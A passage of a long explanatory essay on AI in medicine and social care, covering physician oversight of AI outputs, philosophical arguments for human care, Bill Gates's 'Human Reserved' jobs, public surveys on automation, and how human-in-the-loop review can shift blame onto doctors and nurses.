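One reason to keep decisions with professionals is that, unlike software, they have careers to lose. A medical board can suspend a doctor or end her career. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces new policy against licensing AI as a physician. A resolution that members submitted to the AMA (2026) in March would go further. It asks the association to draft model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the umbrella body for the boards that license doctors, from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

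Discipline removes bad practitioners, and the threat of it makes the others careful. Regulators have a substitute for removal. Utah can end Doctronic's program at any time, and a company that finds a fault in its software can correct it for every patient at once, whereas a board deals with doctors one by one. The deterrent is harder to replace, because the company's managers may fear losing a contract much less than a doctor fears losing her license.

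The threat of a lawsuit improves care only if the doctor could have prevented the error. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asked Wachter whether it is fair to sue a physician who trusted an AI that had been right the last 20 times. Punishing that physician might make the next one more careful, but it might also teach her to order extra tests to protect herself.

Like Khosla, the AMA has a financial interest, because it represents physicians, whose income depends on the work in question. That is a reason to look closely at its claims about what only physicians can do. Wachter told Tradeoffs that physicians have "pretty good lobbies" and that health care should not be about jobs.

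### Will doctors spend the saved time with patients?

Eric Topol, the cardiologist who criticized the evidence in the *JAMA* essay, hopes AI will give doctors back the time they have lost to paperwork. An AI scribe listens to the visit and writes the notes, so the doctor can look at the patient instead of typing. The scribe, or software connected to it, can then book tests, submit prescriptions, handle billing and remind the patient to measure her blood pressure. Topol says such systems have already saved clinicians time and reduced burnout.

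The time saved may be small. The host of Tradeoffs cited a study in which scribes cut the time doctors spent on documentation by 5 to 10%. For a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes and sees 20 patients, that is 6 to 12 minutes a day, or 18 to 36 seconds per patient.

Part of Topol's hope doesn't depend on shorter paperwork, because a doctor who listens for ten minutes gives the patient more than one who types for ten minutes. Wachter says that patients notice the doctor looking them in the eye, and that AI scribes are so popular at his hospital that some doctors might threaten to leave if it turned them off.

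Whether an AI scribe leads to longer visits depends partly on who controls the schedule. We can't tell from a fall in documentation time how the saved minutes were used. Wachter thinks a health system with slim margins might use them to add one patient a day to each doctor's list. If that visit took 15 minutes, it would use more time than the scribe saved, and the other 20 patients would each get slightly less of the doctor's time than before. The additional patient would benefit, and where people wait weeks for an appointment, this may even be the better use of the time. But it would not achieve what Topol wants, which is to repair the relationship between doctors and patients.

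Topol warns that using AI to push more patients through would be "destructive", and he urges clinicians to stand together against administrators and bargain for longer visits. The software makes longer visits possible, but doctors would have to negotiate for them, and many might reasonably ask for shorter days instead.

The hope that AI will give doctors more time also conflicts with the demand for more oversight. Checking each AI output uses up some of the time that AI saved. A doctor who must approve every routine prescription renewal and dose adjustment may end up with a new kind of paperwork.

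### Does a doctor have to approve every output?

These arguments leave doctors with plenty to do, but they are compatible with letting AI renew a prescription by itself. A yearly visit could reveal what the record leaves out. A doctor could ask what the patient wants from treatment when it starts, and again when her life changes. To keep someone subject to discipline, a named physician could be accountable under her license for a whole service, much as a medical director is, without seeing each case. Wachter notes that hospitals don't know how to bill, or whom to sue, if a doctor doesn't sign the note. Those problems make it hard to remove the signature, but they have little to do with whether it makes the patient safer.

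Wachter accepts most of this. He expects AI to manage cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure from day to day, perhaps with a doctor stepping in when a case looks complex. He compares the change to the arrival of nurse practitioners, whom the profession once doubted and now takes for granted. The comparison is slightly too generous to AI, because nurse practitioners, unlike AI, hold licenses they can lose. The AMA's August framework also leaves room for delegation. It asks physicians to help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that it is not essential everywhere.

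A defender of stricter review can reply that nobody knows in advance which cases are routine. A renewal may look simple only because the patient didn't mention a fall or a new drug from another clinic. The software would never refer that case to Wachter's doctor, and Utah's rules for exceptions have the same weakness. This is a good reason to review everything at first. The reason weakens as evidence accumulates about what the software misses, so it fits the AMA's October principle better than a permanent rule.

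Another reply concerns deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The AMA wants to preserve the independent expertise that doctors need to oversee AI, and doctors who never decide anything may lose it. But approving an AI's decisions is not the same as making them. Ahmad and colleagues also surveyed 476 endoscopists, and 37% thought AI would make endoscopists dependent on it or less skilled, even though an endoscopist stays in charge throughout. They also cite an observational study that found a possible loss of skill after long use of such software. Doctors probably need to handle some cases without AI to remain able to work without it.

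To justify its stricter rule, the American College of Physicians must also assume that a doctor who reviews a renewal at the time will catch errors that regular visits and later audits would catch too late or miss.

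## The case for care by people, however good the machine

Most of the case for keeping a doctor in charge would weaken if AI stopped making mistakes. But some philosophers, sociologists and people who work in care defend human care for reasons that would still hold if AI improved. They argue that in some work a person's attention is part of what the patient or resident receives, and a machine could not provide that even if it did every task perfectly.

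When a bedside sensor in a care home detects movement at night, a robot might help an 88-year-old woman to the toilet and back safely. A care worker might also have noticed that she seemed low and sat with her for five minutes. The home can drop those five minutes or arrange company at another time if they are a pleasant extra, but if they are part of the care, she has received less of it, even though the robot made no mistakes.

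### Care as work and as attention

The political theorist Joan Tronto gave one of the best-known accounts of what caring involves. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she divides it into four phases:

- caring about, which means noticing that someone has a need;
- taking care of, which means accepting responsibility for meeting that need;
- care-giving, the hands-on work, which has to be competent;
- care-receiving, in which the person responds and the carer learns whether the care helped.

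She later added "caring with", by which she meant that a society should share out the work of care fairly.

A sensor can detect some of a resident's needs, and a good enough robot could do the hands-on work. Responsibility is harder to hand over, because the home's manager has obligations to the resident whatever software the home uses. Software can collect the resident's feedback on her care, but somebody has to be willing to change the arrangement if she is unhappy.

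The people who buy the software can also fail to notice what workers and residents need. *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, 2026) describes a care worker who has spent the last hour of a twelve-hour night shift on paperwork that a new AI transcription tool was supposed to handle. The tool appears to save time on a dashboard, but nobody asked her or the residents what they needed.

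In *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh studies "connective labor", the work of understanding another person emotionally and reflecting that understanding back. Therapists, teachers and chaplains do this work, and their results partly depend on it. Pugh also describes employers who constrain it with scripts, checklists and data entry. A care worker with eight minutes and a form to fill in may give a resident very little attention, so Pugh's account doesn't imply that a person is always better than a machine.

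Defenders of human care often treat three separate claims as one: that receiving care requires a carer who can care, that simulated care deceives, and that giving care shapes the person who gives it. Each could be true even if the others were false, and they require different remedies. For example, a label saying "this is a machine" might end a deception, but it would not make the machine able to care.

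### Can a machine care?

The argument that it can't runs roughly as follows:

1. To receive care, and not merely help, a person has to matter to whoever is giving it.
2. Nobody matters to a machine.
3. So a machine can give help but not care.

A rule for care homes would need a further premise, that people lose something important when they get help without care.

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged care consultant Linda Sparrow, gave an early and much-discussed warning about that loss. It describes an imagined care home in which robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who never need to talk to anyone except each other, relatives and visiting community workers. The Sparrows call this a dystopia. They object even to some robots that do no personal care, because a robot that cleans the floor, for instance, may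 take away a lonely resident's chat with the cleaner.

Robert Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots in aged care*, where he accepts that robots may turn out to be more capable than pessimists forecast. He argues that older people need respect and recognition from others, and that robots can give neither. Someone could lack both and still feel content, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the loss.

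One reply to this objection is that people could matter to a machine. *Caring Robots*, a Practical Ethics post, argues that a humanoid robot with real sympathy would be "the best carer possible". It also points out that such a robot would no longer be only a machine, and asks whether we should treat it as a person. If we should, a care home couldn't buy one as equipment and run it all night. So a robot that overcomes the objection may not be the cheap, tireless worker that care homes hope for.

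*In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), by the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom, offers a more practical reply. They ask how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, setting aside whether AI feels anything. Empathizing tires people, and they tend to empathize more with those who resemble them. Software can answer the fiftieth complaint of the day as patiently as the first. The four acknowledge serious pitfalls but think AI's expressions of empathy could make people better off.

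This reply is strongest on a badly run ward. At five in the morning, an exhausted nurse may feel nothing for the patient whose dressing she is changing. If care requires feeling, he isn't receiving any, which seems too harsh a judgment of her work. A defender of human care can reasonably answer that she is still able to care, and that she is giving him time and effort she could spend elsewhere. But this answer shifts the emphasis from what she feels to what she gives up. It also leaves open how much the patient would lose if a machine changed the dressing gently and on time.

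How much patients lose when a machine replaces a person seems to depend on the situation. Few people with diabetes would want a sympathetic person to set their insulin dose if a machine could set it better. Someone who is dying and afraid at night might gladly accept less technical skill to have a person sit beside them. The argument that machines can't care applies equally to both cases, so a hospital can't use it alone to decide where to put its staff.

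### When a person would rather have a machine

Some people may want a machine because it lets them get help without another person present. A man who needs help on the toilet might find it humiliating to have a stranger see him, and more so if it is a different stranger each week. A machine would give him privacy and some control over when he goes.

Human attention can also be unwelcome because of its tone. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *My parents' dementia felt like the end of joy*, a daughter describes how her father, a World War II veteran, yells and swears when a nurse coos at him in a singsong voice. She doesn't blame him. She admires the people who build care robots mainly for their attitude to dementia, because they look for new ways for people who have it to connect and have fun.

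This is a hard case for defenders of human care because it rests on dignity and choice, which they also value. Robert Sparrow accepts that there is an argument for robots when the people they look after have chosen them, but he worries that designers and managers decide what older people can choose from. If the alternative to a robot is a rushed stranger, we can infer little from the man's choice of the robot about what he would have wanted from a care worker he knew and trusted.

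He may also want a machine to help him in the bathroom and a person to keep him company at breakfast. Suppose care workers spend 90 minutes a day with him, including 60 on washing, dressing and using the toilet. If a machine takes over those tasks, the home could have staff spend the hour keeping him company, or it could cut an hour of staff time. Whether doctors can spend the time they save with AI scribes on patients similarly depends on the clinic's schedule. The man's preference for a machine doesn't justify leaving him alone for the rest of the day, but it may make it easier for the home to do so.

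### Is simulated care a deception?

Sparrow and Sparrow also object that companion robots deceive. They argue that a robot companion comforts an older person by leading her to believe, falsely, that it is fond of her and pleased to see her. In their view, it is wrong to comfort people by giving them false beliefs about who cares for them, so using such robots for comfort is wrong even if it makes people happier. Their objection rests on the thought that people want friends and would not settle for the impression of having them.

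The weakest premise is that comfort from AI depends on a false belief. People cry over characters in novels without believing the characters exist. Many users of AI companions likewise know they are talking to software, so they are not being deceived about what it is. How the companions affect them is a separate question that needs evidence.

The argument is more convincing for someone with advanced dementia, who may not remember that the friendly voice is a machine. But a complete ban on deception would also rule out a good deal of human care. Suppose a resident whose husband died years ago asks every evening when he is coming. A kind care worker may say he is running late, because the truth would make her grieve again each night. If this is acceptable, a comforting falsehood is not always wrong.

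The care worker's excuse doesn't cover everyone who might use it, though. She tells the lie for one resident's sake, knows the harm it may do, and can stop if it begins to upset the resident. A company that designs a product to express affection for every user may earn more from users who believe it. *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, 2026) uses the term "care-washing" for a related problem, in which products sound concerned with users' dignity and wellbeing while serving the company. The paper adds that once people accept that technology can care, they may come to treat human company as optional.

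Both concerns are about what companies tell people, and regulators could address them without keeping robots out of care homes. The deception argument doesn't apply to a machine that washes someone's hair without simulating enjoyment.

### What caring does for the carer

Both of those arguments concern the person who receives care. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks what the carer would lose. People learn empathy, patience and how to depend on one another partly by looking after someone. These qualities benefit the carer and, later, other people. If machines take over the work, fewer people will get this practice, so something valuable may disappear even if the machines look after everyone just as well.

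This is deskilling applied to character. An obvious objection is that caring can also make people worse. A daughter who has slept four hours a night for two years may be more resentful than when she started, and she may have lost her job. Emmer De Albuquerque Green notes that carers are disproportionately women whose societies have long undervalued them. Praising the moral benefits of caring without helping carers would add to the injustice.

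Vallor thinks robots could relieve carers of some of the load so that they can go on caring without exhaustion. By her argument, a robot that does the lifting is therefore better than one that lets a son stop visiting.

It also seems odd to keep a person in a job for the good of his own character. If a machine could move a mother with less pain, her son could hardly insist on lifting her himself because it taught him patience. Vallor's argument works best where the person receiving care loses nothing, or wants the carer to be involved. It is stronger for families and friends than for paid staff, who already get more than enough practice during long shifts.

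### What people in social care asked for

Sparrow and Sparrow ended their paper by proposing that older people themselves deliberate about the use of robots in aged care. A University of Oxford project on generative AI later did something similar for a wider group. According to the university's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, the collaboration began in February 2024, after a roundtable there, and grew to more than 70 people and organizations. Adult social care is the British term for help that lets people with a disability, illness or other needs live as independently as they can.

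People who use care, care workers, care providers and technology suppliers each had a working group, and each group wrote its own statement, guidance or pledge. Another group examined all these documents, and then the whole collaboration met in Oxford to agree on what "responsible use" means. The organizers call this method co-production, because people who receive care help write the result as equals.

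The researchers also interviewed care workers about how they use AI. Many had not started, mainly because they were unsure of the rules. Others used tools such as ChatGPT to write care plans, activity plans and meeting notes, which was especially common among workers whose first language isn't English. Some asked AI about a resident's symptoms or had it draft letters, and some people talked to chatbots about their problems. People said AI helped them manage heavy paperwork, speak up and find new ideas, but they worried about breaching privacy and not fully understanding its limits.

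These uses mostly leave washing, lifting and sitting with people to care workers. This is only weak evidence of which tasks workers want to keep, because the project studied generative AI, which can't physically wash or lift anyone. The white paper also gives no figures for how common each use was.

The participants first considered what care is for, then asked how AI might help or harm it. They settled on a list of values: "human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing". They defined AI use as responsible if it supports these values and does not undermine, harm or "unfairly breach" them. IMPACT's own study, *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* (2026), describes the broader aim of good support more simply, as "having a life" and not just "services".

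Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care*, describe a care-centric approach, which they contrast with the usual practice of starting from a problem, such as a staff shortage, and looking for tasks to automate. Under the care-centric approach, a manager short of two care workers would ask what residents get from those workers' hours before asking how many of the hours a robot would save.

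The Oxford definition doesn't require a person to do the caring. Its references to "independence" and "choice and control" could both support the man who wants a machine in the bathroom, and the word "unfairly" implies that some breaches are fair. People can use the definition to argue about a particular machine in a particular home. Emmer De Albuquerque Green also claims that machines can't care, which is much more restrictive.

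Carers elsewhere also judge robots partly by what the robots do. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) compares caregivers' views of several kinds of robot. Many caregivers said that robots should support people, not replace them. One saw few ethical issues in a robot that helps patients move, as long as it suited each person's needs. Others worried about job losses from robots that deliver supplies or monitor vital signs. Fetching supplies is about the least personal work in a hospital, so this worry is more about the worker's livelihood than the patient's care.

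### Bill Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs

Both worries appear in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published in August 2026. He calls for a plan to make sure that AI does more good than harm. As part of it, he wants societies to set aside some work for people even when machines could do it better and more cheaply. He calls this work "Human Reserved" and compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to.

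Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) gives Gates's two reasons for keeping some jobs off-limits to AI. Some workers have little realistic chance of retraining if a machine takes their job, and in other work the human contact is itself valuable. These reasons lead to different kinds of protection. Gates told Axios, in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, that some jobs might stay human forever, while others would be protected temporarily, for example for factory workers near the end of their careers. Temporary protection is a way to soften unemployment. It doesn't depend on any view about care, since a car door is no worse when a robot fits it.

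Gates's main example of valuable contact is the care his father received before dying of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. Professional carers looked after him around the clock and could understand what he needed even when he couldn't express it clearly. "No robot could or should have done it," Gates wrote, as quoted in HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*. Whether a robot could do this work and whether it should are separate questions. The carers' skill at understanding his father is a reason to prefer them only until a machine understands patients better. Gates's other example doesn't depend on people being more skilled than machines. He sees no technical reason why a robot couldn't tell someone that they have an incurable disease, but thinks that it still shouldn't.

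Gates also suggested to Axios that childcare and jury service be reserved for people. He said that in "a very extreme form" of the plan, he could imagine reserving at most 40% of jobs at first. He would also tax robots and AI use to give employers less reason to replace people.

Gates doesn't expect every country to draw the line in the same place. According to The National, he wrote that some might insist on human care for the elderly, but that Japan "may welcome a care-giving robot" because its workforce is shrinking and it has too few young people to look after the old. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about his father. If no robot should have cared for his father in Seattle, a shortage of workers doesn't explain why one should care for someone in Osaka. Gates could answer that older people in Japan would lose the same thing, but that a robot is better than nobody. In that case,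 a country would reserve care work for people only if it had enough workers and could pay them.

### What Americans would refuse to automate

Gates leaves open who should decide which jobs qualify, but surveys suggest what voters might choose. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for today's AI and then for an imagined AI that does the job better than people and costs less. The share of occupations that the public would automate rose from 30% to 58%, so much of the resistance was about performance.

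For 12% of occupations, or roughly 113 of them, the researchers concluded that people objected on principle. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from the study on a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7:

| Job | Score |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative cases | 5.62 |
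| Athletes | 5.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

The study averaged only about 25 ratings per occupation, so the large gap between childcare workers and file clerks is more informative than the order near the top. Relational care also can't explain the whole list. People may object to a robot athlete because sport is about seeing what people can do, and to a robot judge because they want a fellow citizen to answer for the ruling.

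The study asked people to imagine an AI that outperforms human therapists, and some may not have been able to. Someone who is sure that software could never understand a marriage may call AI therapy repugnant when they really object that it wouldn't work. Other people may dislike AI in general. In research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most American opponents of AI said that they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. People who morally objected to AI in one area, such as art, chatbots, legal tools or romantic companions, also tended to object to it in the others, which suggests that these objections may come from one general attitude. General dislike can't explain why people in the Harvard study objected so much more to AI childcare than to AI filing, but it may have raised all the scores.

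Other polls show how much people's answers depend on the way the question is asked. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, respondents of all ages and both parties, answering in their own words, named nursing, teaching, therapy and caregiving as work in which AI can't replace a person. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports on a survey that gave 2,500 adults a list of tasks. They were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, but also with AI doing their taxes or driving their taxi. Few people want a personal relationship with their tax preparer, so that discomfort is probably about the consequences of a mistake.

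Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay better and employ disproportionately many women and White workers. Following public opinion by reserving these jobs for people could therefore protect many women while widening racial and economic inequality.

### Reserving a job or reserving a task

Another problem with a list of protected occupations is that each job is a bundle of tasks. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, uses the term "task encroachment" for machines gradually taking over more of the tasks that people once did. A care worker washes people, lifts them, gives them their tablets, writes notes and keeps them company. If the law reserved her whole job for people, she would have to keep typing the notes that many care workers are glad to hand to ChatGPT. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed American workers and found that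 their most common reason for wanting to automate a task was to free up time for more valuable work.

Gates seems to favor reserving particular tasks for people rather than whole fields. He told Axios that he wouldn't completely ban AI in education or health care, and The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens* takes him to mean that people would decide which functions inside a hospital to keep. His example is breaking the news of an incurable disease, which any of several professionals might do.

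Reserving tasks for people works well for an event like that, which has a beginning and an end. Company is harder to reserve because it usually happens during something else. A care worker learns that a resident is feeling low while washing her, just as the Sparrows' cleaner chats while doing the floor. If a machine does the washing and the law reserves only conversation, the care worker no longer has a reason to be in the room.

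A government that wanted to protect this contact could give each resident a right to a certain amount of a care worker's time, whatever the machines do. Unlike a ban on care robots, a right would let the man who prefers a machine in the bathroom decline a worker's help. Inspectors could count the minutes more easily than they could tell whether anyone had paid attention to the resident, and care workers with a quota to record might end up making the kind of scripted visit that Pugh describes.

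## The case that human review shifts blame onto workers

Any rule that reserves a decision for a person assumes that the person can make it. Some critics agree with the doctors' associations that people should control AI in care, but deny that a reviewer at the end of the process has that control. They argue that a nurse who approves an AI's output often can't tell whether it is wrong, or can't change it even if she knows it is, so her approval mainly determines who is blamed later.

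### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two young pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated planes, where pilots mainly monitor. The plane stalled, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.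 Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish traces the blame partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. If the autopilot met this standard, the failure is treated as the pilot's. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an article by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, reports that the vast majority of AI medical devices similarly rely on a clinician to verify their outputs. It argues that manufacturers now use this check to pass risk from their products to the people who use them.

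The pilots made a mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough time and knowledge to correct it. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers and managers. She doesn't oppose automation, which has made flying much safer, and she writes about public blame, not legal liability.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses, because the screen showed that the machine had delivered no dose. The public didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and when they could see that something was wrong. The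 second condition applies to a doctor who dismisses a correct AI warning, because the record shows that she saw it.

### How a reviewer gets a flawed system approved

Elish focuses mostly on what happens after a failure. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, asks how a flawed system comes into use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 such policies and finds that people can't do the checking they require. He also finds that the policies make it acceptable to use algorithms with serious faults, because officials assume that people can do this checking.

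Suppose a hospital wants software that recommends which patients can go home, and its doctors object that the software underestimates how ill some patients are. The hospital promises that a nurse will check every recommendation. The objection now sounds weaker, although nobody has fixed the software or shown that the nurse can catch its mistakes. Without that promise, the hospital might have had to fix the software or give it up.

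Green argues that vendors and agencies can "have it both ways" by promoting an algorithm as better than human judgment, then pointing to human judgment as the safeguard when someone asks about the algorithm's errors. If the algorithm fails anyway, the blame moves to the frontline workers who used it.

His subject is government, but doctors have made much the same complaint about hospitals. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review of medical AI to "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) make the related point that clinicians' watchfulness is unreliable, and so call for better design. People can therefore want doctors in charge and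 still doubt that telling them to watch the AI will do much good.

Green's argument depends on how many errors reviewers miss. If they caught nearly all of them, a flawed algorithm with a reviewer might be good enough to use.

Emanuel and his co-authors share Green's doubts about reviewers, but they would remove the reviewer once the AI is good enough to work alone. Green doesn't think agencies should simply drop human oversight. If an agency relied on reviewers to make an algorithm safe and they can't, it has a reason to reconsider the algorithm. Both conclusions can be right, for different systems. An insulin program that outperforms doctors may not need a reviewer, while discharge software that misjudges some patients needs more than a check by one tired nurse. Removing the reviewer would also keep her from being blamed for the AI's mistakes, so the complaint about blame isn't by itself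 a reason for more human control.

### A lump in the thyroid

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, opens with a doctor doing a routine ultrasound scan of a patient's thyroid, a gland in the neck. She finds a lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If she accepts the warning, the patient may have a biopsy and other care that he doesn't need and that could harm him. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. And if the tool was right, the patient gets a late diagnosis and she may be liable for the delay.

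Suppose the doctor is right in 97 of 100 such disagreements. If she overrides every warning, she writes 100 justifications, spares 97 people a needless biopsy and delays three cancer diagnoses. The 97 will never know they avoided one, but each of the other three has a record showing that she dismissed a warning. If she accepts every warning, 97 people have a needless biopsy, but few will blame her for being careful. Patients might reasonably think that three earlier diagnoses are worth 97 needless biopsies, but the doctor has her own reason to accept the warnings, whatever the patients would prefer.

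The developer decides how readily the tool warns, but the doctor and the patient bear most of the burden when a warning is wrong. A developer who makes the tool more sensitive can advertise that it misses fewer cancers, but the clinic then has to handle more false alarms.

The doctor controls the decision and has her own evidence from the scan, so this isn't quite a moral crumple zone. She would face a similar choice if a colleague disagreed with her, but he could explain what worried him and would share responsibility for his advice. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that clinicians must instead overrule "black box" algorithms while caring for patients "at the limits of time and attention". The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this makes doctors the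 "final guarantors" of systems whose errors they can't reliably detect.

### What nurses told the AI Now Institute

The thyroid doctor can at least refuse the AI's advice, but some nurses report that they can't. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a nurse called Susan on a twelve-hour night shift. She had asked not to work it, but all week she couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. A remote nurse, whose name she never learns, interrupts her with an alert about another patient. Susan then checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors. Elsewhere on the ward, an older man throws a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse" that can't understand his accent. By morning Susan has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

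Susan is fictional. Wells and Park composed her shift from the experiences of real nurses, so it illustrates what can happen but doesn't show how often it does, or whether one nurse ever faces so much of it in one night.

They held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to the Chinese news service Gelonghui. They listed the tools that nurses mentioned in the focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and sorted them by function. They left out older scoring systems that follow fixed rules set by experts. They examined three products more closely: Timpani, which schedules shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's software for patients' charts.

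All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, a union that wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of buying technology to make nurses' jobs easier. Mills Rodrigo, writing for Tech Policy Press, says the union is more critical of AI than other American unions. The AI Now Institute campaigns on these issues and calls its health care work "action-oriented". Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common the problems are or to compare types of hospital. The study is therefore useful mainly as evidence of how oversight can fail.

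Timpani has drawn more public complaints than the other two products. HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed it with the data company Palantir and uses it at about 130 sites. Nurses told Wells and Park that it had scheduled people for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

HCA answers that nursing leaders make the final decisions, according to *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by Wired. That nominally keeps a human in the loop, but a leader can do little with that authority if she has no spare nurses to call. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, told Wired that she had requested 50 particular shifts in four months and got different ones over half the time. On some recent shifts,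 all four of her colleagues were junior, and she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she helped her colleagues. If one of those patients had deteriorated, the hospital would probably have questioned the nurses on the ward before the people who configured the software.

HCA also objects that the opinions of 16 union members can't show whether Timpani works, and says the software saves managers time. HCA Healthcare (2025) put the saving at hundreds of hours for nursing leaders in its own magazine. That may well be true, but the nurses who spoke to Wired said they now spent more time trading shifts and appealing schedules. The software may have saved managers time partly by giving nurses more to do.

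The best figures on whether nurses can override clinical software come from a survey that National Nurses United published in 2024. Among nurses whose workplaces use automated systems to predict patient outcomes, 40% said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgment (Advisory Board, 2024). Healthcare Brew reports that 48% of respondents said automated reports often didn't match their own assessments, and that 29% couldn't override the AI. The union has an interest in these results, and even in its survey fewer than half of the nurses lacked the power to override. But "human oversight" is the wrong term for the work of nurses who can't override the software.

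Correcting an AI's mistakes also takes time, and employers may want that time for something else. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) reports complaints from nurses on Kaiser's advice line that AI and workplace surveillance put speed and cost savings ahead of safety. A nurse whose employer times her calls has a reason to accept the AI's suggestion and move on.

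Other nurses seem to like the tools they use. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for educating patients, communication and administrative tasks, and that it improves care and workflow. This doesn't contradict the union's complaints, because a nurse can throw away a leaflet that AI drafted for her, but she can't throw away her schedule.

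### Oversight by institutions

These critics want more control over AI than a reviewer can provide. They would move much of the checking from individual workers to the organizations that build, buy and run the systems.

Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A hospital that followed the first stage would have to test whether its nurses catch the discharge software's errors in the few minutes they actually have. If they didn't, the hospital couldn't count their review as a safeguard.

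Where people do check outputs, critics want them to have the means to do it properly. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, name four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. They want hospitals to ensure these conditions are met from the purchase of a system until its retirement. Their list resembles the one from Sterz and colleagues but makes time a separate condition. If a ward has 30 patients and a proper check takes four minutes, checking one recommendation for each patient takes two hours of nursing time, which the hospital has to pay for if it wants real oversight.

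The critics' argument implies that developers have a duty to test a tool where people will use it and to publish how often its warnings are false. The thyroid doctor would still have to decide, but she would know whether such a warning is right one time in three or one time in thirty.

Critics also want workers to have a say before a hospital buys an AI tool. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes a moderate version of this request in an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). He also discusses the work that a new tool can add to a shift. Nurses' unions ask for more. A president of the California Nurses Association, quoted by 404 Media, demanded that workers be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed". At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, nurses won a contract in 2024 that bars the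 hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to Healthcare Brew.

Nurses can warn a buyer about problems that a sales demonstration won't reveal, such as an alert that will keep interrupting the medicine round. A veto is harder to defend because a union could use it to block a tool that helps patients but threatens jobs. The union has the same kind of financial interest as the AMA.

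A more basic limit of institutional oversight is that it can come too late. A monthly audit won't prevent a wrong dose tonight, so a person will still need to check some outputs before they are used. Testing and public approval are also slow, and a small clinic may have nobody to run the tests. Patients without a doctor would wait longest for any help the software could give.

### Would workers take less care?

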